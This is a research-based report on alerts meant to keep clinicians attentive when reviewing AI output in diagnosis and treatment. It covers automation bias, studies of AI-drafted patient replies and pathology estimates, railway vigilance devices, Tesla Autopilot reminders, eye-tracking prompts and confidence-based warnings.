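# Alerts that keep clinicians attentive when AI does part of the diagnosis or treatment

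## Why clinicians stop checking AI, and what an engagement alert is

An engagement alert is a signal in medical software meant to keep or regain a clinician's attention to work that an AI system is doing. These alerts are used in partly automated systems, where AI does part of a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician remains responsible for the result. The AI may mark suspicious areas on a scan, draft a letter or adjust an insulin dose, and a radiologist, family doctor or nurse has to notice when it goes wrong. AHRQ, the US federal agency for health care research, calls the clinician the "final filter" and says this arrangement only works if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

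### Errors in AI-drafted replies to patients

A primary care doctor opens a message about a sick child. A language model has already drafted a reply with general advice about stomach viruses, which she can edit or send. The child has textbook symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, and needs urgent care.

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues put 20 practising doctors in this position. The doctors came from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and could change them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a typo in the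 name of a medicine, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the missed ketoacidosis.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors let each faulty draft through, and the average doctor missed 66.6% of the errors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis, and one caught all four errors. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

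Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports that Raj Ratwani, who directs the human factors centre at MedStar Health (one of the institutions behind the study), later told an event at Duke that 75% of physicians missed the error. That figure is the top of the range given by epocrates, a medical reference service, which is 13 to 15 doctors out of 20 (65% to 75%), depending on the error. Ratwani's conclusion does not depend on the difference. He argued that people "generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks", so a doctor reading the draft is not always a dependable safeguard.

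The simulation was small, with twenty volunteers and four errors. Every doctor worked from drafts, so nobody knows how often the same doctors would have made mistakes, such as missing ketoacidosis, when writing their own replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots among them, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. Dartmouth researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors also found that the AI drafts they tested often missed clinical context and needed editing, as Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports. Drafts that plainly need work keep doctors reading, so the simulation is closer to what happens once most drafts are good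 enough to send.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Two terms from the study of pilots and control-room operators describe what goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system because it has usually been reliable. They often overlap, but a clinician can show one without the other. A doctor who studies the chart, sees that it conflicts with the computer's answer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias but not complacency. A doctor who no longer opens the chart is complacent, though this usually causes no harm.

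Clinicians who stop checking AI make two kinds of mistakes. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In an error of omission, clinicians miss something because the software did not flag it. The standard example is a radiologist who misses a visible cancer on a mammogram because the software marked nothing.

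Errors of omission are easy to underrate because when an AI system flags nothing, it looks like a finding that nothing is wrong. A regulator whom Carl Macrae interviewed for a study of AI safety in English healthcare pointed out that an imaging system may recognise a hundred kinds of abnormality and still have no concept of "normal". An unmarked scan from such a system means only that it detected none of those hundred. Drafted text makes the two errors harder to separate, because the doctor who sends the stomach-virus reply has both followed wrong advice and overlooked a diagnosis that the draft never mentioned.

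Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds of error in one experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Every case contained one real prescribing error. For three patients, the software gave a correct alert about the error. For another three, it did no checking, and the students knew this. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the real error and a false alert about a safe drug.

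| Software | Cases in which students missed the real error | Cases in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty alerts | 78% | 64% |

So correct alerts helped the students a great deal, and faulty ones left them worse off than having no software at all. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check against an on-screen drug reference. This general instruction was not enough to keep students from being misled by wrong or missing alerts. Students may rely on software more than a hospital pharmacist would, but the problem is not confined to beginners or to old software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had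 received training in AI.

### Why reliability, time pressure and workload make checking worse

If an AI system errs once in 200 cases (an illustrative figure), a clinician who checks every answer will, on average, do 199 checks that change nothing for each one that matters. With each of those 199 checks, the clinician has more reason to expect that the next will change nothing either, and that expectation is nearly always right. AHRQ calls the decline in attention that can follow "vigilance decrement." Biro and colleagues suspected that the same thing happened in their own study, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. Clinicians may therefore check a more accurate AI less carefully. Whether patients benefit depends on whether the number of AI errors falls faster than the share of them that clinicians catch.

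Time pressure and heavy workloads discourage checking because it uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save. If a radiologist has to read the whole scan as carefully as before, the software has added a step. Hospitals usually buy these tools to relieve overloaded staff, who have the least time to check the results. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the worst combination as a clinician using a generally reliable system while handling several tasks at the end of a shift. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, a few participants had seen colleagues accept AI results because clicking onward was much easier than checking them.

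The evidence that workload increases automation bias is weaker than one might expect. Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of the cases and interrupted the students mid-task, but neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some laboratory studies outside medicine and reduced it in others.

### The 2026 pathology experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects medical specialists. The specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this percentage before running genetic tests on a tumour, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. Pathologists normally judge the percentage by eye, and they often disagree.

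Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and most had more than 15 years of experience. Through a web page, they estimated the percentage in the same 20 images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that made its own mistakes. Its estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and considerably off on the others.

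The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted the cases in which an expert first placed the image on the correct side of the 25% line, then moved it to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In 29 others, the expert corrected a wrong first judgement after seeing correct AI advice.

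These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 of 280 in each condition), but they were larger with it. The final estimate in these cases was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test that difference for significance.

They also measured anchoring, which is the pull that a number exerts on a person's judgement simply because the person has seen it. The usual model treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

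final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The weight w is 0 if the expert ignored the AI and 1 if the expert copied it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression of this form but let the two weights vary separately. The expert's first estimate received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. Under the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

Giving an adviser's estimate about half the weight is roughly rational if the adviser is competent and independent. But experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own. If a sample has 20% tumour cells, and the expert correctly estimates 20% but the AI estimates 40%, splitting the difference gives 30%. The expert hasn't trusted the AI blindly, but the sample still goes to a sequencing test for which it has too few tumour cells.

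Experience reduced reliance on the AI somewhat. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it a little less, but those who felt confident with the AI on the screen relied on it more. Average confidence rose when the AI was present. This is a problem for any design that prompts a second look only when the clinician feels unsure.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so wrong AI estimates must overturn correct judgements more than 7% of the time. On the other hand, the experts never repeated the task without AI, and some would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt anyway. The countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure on pathologists, which comes from their pile of cases. Because this AI was visibly fallible, the experiment is better evidence about automation bias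 than about the complacency that grows over months with a system that is nearly always right.

Other work in pathology has found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. In 12 observations (0.2%), a correct diagnosis became incorrect because the pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer. That rate covers all cases, not only those in which the AI erred, so it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI rarely errs, the rate can be low even when pathologists check its errors poorly.

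### Vigilance as a new kind of work

Checking AI takes work, often work that did not exist before the AI was introduced. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, found this in 40 interviews with 35 people who developed, used, managed or regulated AI in English healthcare. He used the term "vigilance dependencies" for arrangements that are safe only as long as somebody stays highly attentive. One example was having to cross-check, one by one, every area of a chest X-ray that the AI had highlighted. One clinician objected to AI that would fill a list of urgent cases with junk. Several participants wanted the clinician to read the scan instead, and the AI to look for what the clinician had missed.

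The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and they record what informed people worried about, not how often it happened. But they point to a problem that the experiments leave out, which is that a hospital can introduce an AI tool and write "the clinician reviews the output" into its procedure without anyone deciding how to do that review, a job that people do badly. Long reliance on the AI may also weaken the skills that clinicians need to review its output, as one study of colonoscopy suggests. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that including a human in the workflow is therefore not enough, and that the design has to keep the human actively involved. Engagement alerts are one way to try to do this.

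### What counts as an engagement alert

An engagement alert concerns the clinician's attention to the AI's work. It may check whether anyone is still watching, or point to an AI answer that deserves a second look. Hospitals already have many alerts, but most are of other kinds. A patient alarm concerns the patient's condition, as when a monitor beeps because blood oxygen has dropped. An ordinary decision-support alert concerns a clinical decision, usually the clinician's own. In the prescribing system that Lyell and colleagues built, for example, the doctor enters a drug and a box appears with a warning about the error and its details. The doctor then either removes the drug or overrides the alert by dismissing it and giving a reason.

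The same signal can belong to more than one of these groups. When an automated insulin system sounds because it can no longer control a patient's blood sugar, the sound is both a patient alarm and a call for a person to take over. A drug-interaction warning is ordinary decision support if the doctor chose the drug. If an AI system proposed the prescription and the doctor was about to approve it, the same warning works as an engagement alert because it warns the doctor that the AI may be wrong. Clinicians have limited attention for all three groups, so alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after receiving many of them, can spread from one group to another.

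The table sets out six kinds of engagement alert. Some products combine several of them.

| Kind | What triggers it | What the clinician must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Time, inactivity or signs of inattention, whatever the AI's output | Show that they are attending, for example by pressing a button | The response becomes a reflex |
| Output warning | An estimate that a particular AI answer may be wrong | Look at that answer again | The AI is wrong with high confidence and no warning appears |
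| Required-action prompt | The clinician is about to see or accept the AI's answer | Complete a step first, such as recording their own diagnosis | People complete the step without thinking |
| Disagreement alert | The clinician's own decision differs from the AI's | Reconsider, then keep or change the decision | A correct clinician gives way to a wrong AI; no alert appears when both are wrong |
| Planted case | The software inserts a case with a known answer into routine work | Handle it like any other case | Clinicians learn to spot the planted cases |
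| Handover alert | An automated treatment system is returning control, or is about to | Take over the treatment | The alert comes too late for someone who has lost track of the patient |

A planted case is an alert in a loose sense, since it works only if the clinician does not recognise it at the time. This report includes it because it has the same purpose as other engagement alerts, which is to keep clinicians looking for errors that rarely occur.

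The six kinds of alert also differ in whether they need a usable estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong. An output warning needs one, but one of the technologists Macrae interviewed doubted that a neural network's confidence score can supply it, because such networks can be "highly confident *and* wrong". Attention checks, required-action prompts and planted cases don't need this estimate, so they can work even when the software detects no problem. However, they also interrupt or test the clinician on many occasions when the AI's answer is good.

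## Checks that the person is still paying attention

The attention check is the oldest kind of engagement alert. In its simplest form, when a timer runs out, a light or sound prompts the person to respond, usually by pressing something. Responding restarts the timer. If the person doesn't respond, the signal intensifies, and eventually the system stops the machine or switches off the automation. Railways have used such checks for decades, so nearly all the evidence comes from train drivers and, more recently, car drivers.

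### The German train device

On older locomotives, the driver had to keep a handle pressed down, and a dead body or any heavy object could do that just as well. The German Federal Railway therefore used a device, the Sifa, that the driver also had to release at intervals. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, describe its cycle:

| Seconds since the last release | What happens |
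|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | The driver holds down a pedal, lever or button; letting go briefly restarts the cycle |
| 30 | A lamp lights up |
| 32.5 | A horn sounds as well |
| 35 | The train brakes to a stop |

Releasing the pedal for more than five seconds also stops the train, so the device detects a driver who falls away from the pedal as well as one who collapses onto it.

The device was much worse at catching a drowsy driver. Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 train drivers, who said that deep sleep was rare at work but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described drivers who had their eyes closed or were snoring and still worked the device a few times before the horn sounded. After several months, operating it had become "second nature". Most drivers released the control every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp was due. At that rate, a driver releases it 1,440 to 2,880 times in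 eight hours of driving, and probably not all of those releases are conscious decisions.

The researchers then recorded brain activity while people operated a Sifa pedal with their eyes closed in a dark, silent chamber. One person drifted into light sleep but kept releasing the pedal at intervals of less than 20 seconds, and never received a warning. The recordings showed a short burst of arousal around each release, just enough for the person to operate the pedal, and the person often drifted back toward sleep within seconds.

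The 1983 paper shows that this can happen, but not how often. It presents sample recordings without a count, and the researchers had chosen the chamber because it made people sleepy. An earlier paper by Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (1977), combined laboratory work with observations on an electric locomotive. It reported, from a study still in progress, that drivers developed a spontaneous rhythm that let them operate the device correctly even at low vigilance. Mostly the same people wrote both papers, so they count as one line of evidence.

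### The Beresfield collision

Independent evidence came from an accident on 23 October 1997, when a coal train ran into the back of another standing near Beresfield station in New South Wales, Australia. The locomotive had a vigilance control with a longer cycle than the German one. After 60 seconds without a response a light flashed, 17 seconds later a bell rang, and after another 17 seconds the brakes came on. The New South Wales Department of Transport's inquiry report, *Coal Train Collision Beresfield NSW*, found that the control was working.

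At 6:30:15 the train passed a caution signal, and its two-man crew did not react. One of them pressed the vigilance button 39 seconds later, and one of them pressed it again 26 seconds after that. At 6:31:46 the train passed a stop signal. The driver braked 16 seconds later, apparently because he saw the train ahead, and hit it at 50 km/h. Braking at the stop signal would probably have prevented the collision, since the train needed about 579 metres to stop and had 678.

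The second press came long before the light was due, which looks like the habit the German researchers had described. The inquiry concluded that the driver was probably so fatigued that he could still do simple, familiar tasks but couldn't respond quickly to critical events. This is partly conjecture, because the recorder did not show which man had pressed the button and neither could remember much.

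The control was also too slow. A full cycle lasted 94 seconds, and the train took 91 seconds to get from the caution signal to the stop signal. If both men had lost consciousness just after pressing the button at the caution signal, the train would have passed the stop signal before the brakes came on. A check has to repeat faster than harm can develop, but more frequent checks also give people more practice at answering without thinking.

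Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, reviewed the vigilance control on similar locomotives after the accident. They concluded that a crew could operate it largely without conscious attention. They recommended improvements, which they expected to reduce the risk of a similar accident but not remove it.

The inquiry proposed that the control should demand specific responses at random, and only from the driver. It thought a system that recognised caution and stop signals and made the driver acknowledge each one would be better still, because the check would be tied to what was happening on the track. Requiring acknowledgement doesn't always work, though. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) cites an Italian study of a driver who missed a stop signal despite a warning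 sound that he had to acknowledge with a button. The system's warnings were usually uninformative or inaccurate, and experienced drivers kept a finger on the button, ready to silence the next one.

### Simulator tests that found no habituation

Ozdemir and colleagues also ran the main study with contrary results, a series of pilot simulations funded by the US Federal Railroad Administration. Nine locomotive drivers each spent up to six hours on the same simulated 300-mile freight route, and the analysis covered eight of them. American locomotives have an "alerter", which starts when the driver has not touched the controls for a set time. In the simulator, it began with a silent five-second countdown on the screen, followed by an alarm and then automatic braking.

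The researchers tested for habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. An unfamiliar stimulus is known to interrupt habituation and restore the original response, so they played new tones at intervals and compared how fast the drivers answered the last alerter before a new tone and the first one after it. Habituated drivers should have been slower before the tone. The drivers took an average of 3.52 seconds before it and 3.75 seconds after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. No driver ever let an alerter run long enough to trigger automatic braking.

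The conditions made habituation hard to detect. The drivers did not know the route, worked under partly unfamiliar rules and had researchers watching them, and some said they felt more attentive than on a normal day. The drivers could also hear up to 13 reminder tones from the experimenter's laptop, which may have repeatedly interrupted any habituation as it began. Six hours is also short compared with years in the job. Ozdemir and colleagues recommended repeating the work on real locomotives.

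Even a much better version of this experiment would not refute the German result, because the two measured different things. Habituated drivers answer late or not at all, whereas the drowsy Sifa users answered on time and often early. People can respond promptly whether they are fully attentive or barely attentive, so response time is a poor way to tell whether an attention check is working.

### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

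The best record of people adapting to an attention check comes from cars. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 drivers for a month as they used a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None of them had used partial automation before. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, steers and controls the speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel.

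The cars in the study checked the driver's attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor detected no force for a while, the central display showed a small icon of grey hands, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could cancel the reminder by turning the wheel or using certain other controls. Otherwise, the hands turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone and slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

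The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first, silent stage, after three seconds on average. Sixteen led to a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
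| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers became less attentive around alerts as the month went on, even though their responses to the check improved. Escalated alerts fell by 64% per 1,000 miles, lockouts almost disappeared, and reminders became shorter, but first-stage reminders rose by 26%. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points in the period from ten seconds before an alert to ten seconds after it. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, each rose by nine points.

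The rise of 26% probably understates the change. In the first week, most reminders went to people who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor. By the fourth week, most went to people with both hands off. If the shares in the table hold for all the alerts, reminders to hands-off drivers rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. (The shares come only from alerts with usable video, so this is a rough estimate.)

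Shorter reminders did not mean that drivers were paying more attention, partly because drivers weren't reacting any faster. Those with both hands off the wheel took as long to reach for it in week four as in week one. The reminders were probably shorter because drivers had learned exactly which movement would end them. Drivers had also learned how long they could wait. The car responded to turning force, which a driver can apply without looking up. In 126 cases, drivers used a knee or some other part of the body.

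The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the display where the message appeared. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert, 56% during it and 74% after it. They spent 26% of the time on unrelated activities before the alert and 23% after it. By week four, drivers who took their hands off again after an alert did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

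The study had only fourteen participants, and none of them drove the same car without reminders, so attention might have declined even more if there had been no reminders. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a parallel study of Volvo's system. Two of the three groups in that study were also more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. IIHS, an American research organisation, took part in both studies. Mueller and colleagues looked only at the periods around alerts, not at whole trips, and they could not link the changes to crashes.

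The researchers were also more positive about the reminders than you might expect from these figures. Drivers did adapt to the rules, and the threat of losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip seems to have deterred even the worst offender, who received fewer lockouts as the month went on. The researchers thought drivers could also learn safer habits if the car required something closer to real attention, or escalated sooner for people who kept losing focus, but they had not tested either idea.

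### Reading-time and inactivity prompts for clinicians

A radiologist who approves AI-marked scans too quickly is usually awake. She is pressing keys and opening images, so an inactivity timer like the American alerter would never go off. Such a timer makes more sense where a clinician has little to do while supervising one automated process for a long time, such as software that adjusts a drug dose during an operation. Even there, it would show only that somebody is present and able to press a button.

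For work that consists of separate cases, reading time is the more natural trigger. The software already records when the clinician opens and signs each case. If she signs a chest X-ray after, say, four seconds, a message could prompt her to look again before the report goes out. This needs no new equipment and, unlike the Sifa, responds to something about the work itself.

The threshold is hard to choose. Experienced readers may need only a few seconds for a normal image with an obvious answer. A threshold low enough not to interrupt them will miss careless readings that take slightly longer, while one high enough to catch those will interrupt a lot of competent work and add to alert fatigue. The Tesla drivers' behavior suggests that clinicians would also learn to satisfy the check without paying attention. A doctor who knows that the message appears for readings under ten seconds can leave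 the image open for eleven while dictating the previous report, so recorded reading times would rise without anyone looking at the images more carefully.

A fixed time limit would also have been little help with the AI-drafted patient messages in Biro and colleagues' simulation, because a doctor can spend a minute editing the wording of advice about stomach viruses without thinking of ketoacidosis.

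### Eye-tracking prompts

Eye tracking measures attention more directly, since a radiologist cannot check part of an image that she has not looked at. A live system could use a camera below the screen to estimate where she is looking, and software to add up the time she spends on each region of the image. When she goes to sign the report, the software would highlight any important region she has not looked at. This would be more useful when an AI system draws boxes around suspicious areas, because the boxes may pull her eyes towards what the AI found and away from what it missed.

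Researchers can now measure that pull with eye tracking. The pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) explored whether eye tracking could detect changes in how radiologists search chest X-rays when boxes from detection software are on the screen. Its measures included the time before the eyes first land on a target, how long they stay there and how much of the relevant area they cover. A live prompt would need the coverage measure, but the study used these measures to describe the search and issued no alerts.

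*RadAI* (2026) describes software that is meant to produce training videos without an eye-tracking session for every new case. The software takes a recording of a radiologist's gaze and the finished report, works out which finding the radiologist was pursuing at each moment, and isolates the matching part of the image. An earlier experiment that the paper cites gives some evidence that guiding the eyes can help. Novice radiographers who watched a 20-second replay of another person's search before each image became slightly better at locating lung nodules, with a detection score of 0.60 instead of 0.56 (1 would be perfect). The software is still far from being an attention check because it needs the finished report, whereas a live prompt has to judge the search before the report exists.

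Both of these are research projects. As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented product in routine clinical use in radiology, pathology or endoscopy that prompts a clinician reviewing AI output in response to short reading times, inactivity or unviewed image regions. The closest tools are in endoscopy, where some software times the withdrawal of the scope or tracks which areas the camera has passed over. Those tools monitor how thoroughly the doctor performs the examination, not whether the doctor is checking an AI system's findings.

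The equipment may also be unreliable. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a fixed camera with nine train drivers in a simulator, five of whom also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera lost sight of the drivers' faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they grew tired, so the data were worst when they were most needed. The glasses slipped, and for one driver they lost track of the pupils for five minutes. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system, in its current form, could provide a reliable minute-by-minute assessment. Tracking should be easier in a reading room, because a radiologist sits closer to the screen and moves about less. It would still have to be very reliable, because if the tracker loses her eyes for a few seconds, the software may report that she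 ignored a region she has just examined.

Even with perfect eye tracking, people can look straight at something and not take it in. A prompt about unviewed regions addresses only search errors, in which the eyes never reached the abnormality. It doesn't help if a radiologist looked at a nodule and mistook it for a blood vessel, or saw it but decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't flagged it. And if she learns that the prompt disappears once her gaze has crossed every region, she can clear it by quickly sweeping her eyes across the image, much as drivers could clear Autopilot's prompt by nudging the wheel.

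### Objections to being monitored

An attention check records when someone was not paying attention, and that person may reasonably ask who will read the record. The closest evidence again comes from trains. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers accepted the camera more readily than the glasses, because the glasses were uncomfortable and the camera required nothing of them. But Dunn and colleagues warn that cameras may raise privacy concerns, since users fear reprisals from management if a recording shows them doing something prohibited. The German researchers met similar reluctance decades earlier. Some drivers they interviewed treated the subject as a professional taboo, and the researchers did not press them.

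Clinicians have particular reasons to worry about these checks. A log showing that a radiologist spent six seconds on a scan, or never looked at the lower left lung, would be damaging in a malpractice case, even if six seconds was normal for that kind of scan. A manager could also use the log to rank staff. And it is somewhat unfair for a hospital to buy AI to get through more scans per hour and then criticize its radiologists for reading them quickly.

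Answering the check can also be a burden. Some older German train drivers blamed long use of the Sifa pedal for leg trouble, and Peter and colleagues concluded that the device added to the stress of the job without guaranteeing attention. On-screen prompts avoid the physical strain, but being told to pay attention while already doing so is irritating. That happened often in the Tesla study, where about half of the alerts began when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

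A hospital could meet part of the objection by analysing gaze on the workstation, showing the result only to the clinician and deleting it when she signs the report. Reading times are less sensitive, as most hospital systems record them anyway. But without some record of what clinicians did after each prompt, the hospital cannot find out whether they looked again or just learned to dismiss it. Pooled figures that identify no individual would be a reasonable compromise in a large department, but not in one with three radiologists, where everyone would know whose figures they were.

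## Warnings that a particular AI answer may be wrong

Unlike an attention check, an output warning should appear only beside answers that are probably wrong, so that clinicians can save their closest attention for those. The software therefore has to find the AI's errors, but hospitals gave clinicians roughly that task because the software couldn't do it.

The software can estimate whether an AI answer is doubtful without having the right answer. It can base the estimate on the model's confidence, how unusual the case is, or whether other models agree.

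### Model confidence

Take a program that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, heart failure and normal. For each image, it calculates a raw score for each of the three labels. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 become about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the hospital has set the warning threshold at 80%, this image gets no warning.

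The percentages add up to 100 whatever the image shows. If the patient has tuberculosis, which isn't among the labels, the program still divides 100% between pneumonia, heart failure and normal, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them. A high percentage means that one label scored well above the others, but it is weak evidence that any of them fits.

Developers can test whether the confidence percentages are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. But they can only test this on cases with known answers, and the result may not hold at a hospital with a different scanner or sicker patients.

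Software can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities the model gave to each word, or by asking the model how sure it is. Word probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is, so a fluent paragraph about stomach viruses can score well even if the child has ketoacidosis. Asking the model is also unreliable. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident* reports that such models are quickly becoming more accurate but still lack a sense of their own limits.

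Displaying the AI's confidence also changes how people use its advice. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) cites evidence that, in some settings, people use confident advice more, even when the confidence is uncalibrated. The paper's approach was to alter the advice people saw in order to improve their decisions. That can help if people neglect good advice, but a designer who inflates the AI's confidence also removes the low figures that would have prompted a second look.

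### Unusual inputs

In a second method, the software compares the new case with the AI's training cases and warns if it is too different from them, regardless of the AI's answer. The simplest version checks whether each value, such as age, falls within the range of the training data, so it would warn about a four-year-old if the AI was trained only on adults. For images, the software converts each picture to a list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from those of the training images.

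This method can catch the tuberculosis X-ray if the image looks unlike anything in the training data. It misses wrong answers about ordinary-looking cases, such as the message about the vomiting child. Parents often write similar messages, and most of those children do have a stomach virus. The method also gives false warnings when a case is unusual in a way that doesn't matter, such as an X-ray with an unfamiliar label in the corner.

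The best evidence that these warnings change people's decisions comes from outside medicine. *Warnings and Endorsements*, an online study funded by Harvard Business School, asked people to adjust an AI's predictions. The AI did well on typical cases and worse on unusual ones, so the unusual ones needed larger adjustments. But participants' adjustments for typical and unusual cases were too similar. For example, if typical predictions need no correction and unusual ones need 20 points added, someone who adds 10 points to every prediction is always wrong by 10.

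Participants who saw both typical and unusual cases deviated 143% to 176% more from the optimal prediction than those who saw only one kind. So people handled either kind reasonably well on its own but had trouble telling when to switch. In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced the average deviation by 35%. An "endorsement", which told participants that a case was typical, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages remained effective with data only marginally outside the training range.

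These are large effects for a simple message, but the participants were correcting numbers, whereas a clinician often has to reject a diagnosis and think of another. The experiment also used data in which unusual cases needed larger corrections, and a hospital would have to establish that the same is true for its own AI.

### Comparison with other models

In the third method, the software gives the case to other models. These either answer it independently, and the software checks for disagreement, or rate how likely the first model's answer is to be correct.

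Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each miss a particular diagnosis in 10% of the cases where it applies. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each model's misses have a shared cause that makes all three wrong, all three miss it in at least 50 cases in 1,000, and no warning appears because the models agree.

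Language models are likely to make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text, including the same out-of-date guidelines. The models also read the same patient record, so if nobody has recorded a child's blood sugar, a second and third model will lack it too. The clinician may be reading that record as well, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research finding that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. They count the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly repeats what they already knew.

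### The first Lahore trial: errors without warnings

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several of the city's hospitals have run two related randomized trials. The first measured how much harm unflagged AI errors do, and the second tested a warning.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the first trial in a protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with errors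 that the researchers had planted in three of the six.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

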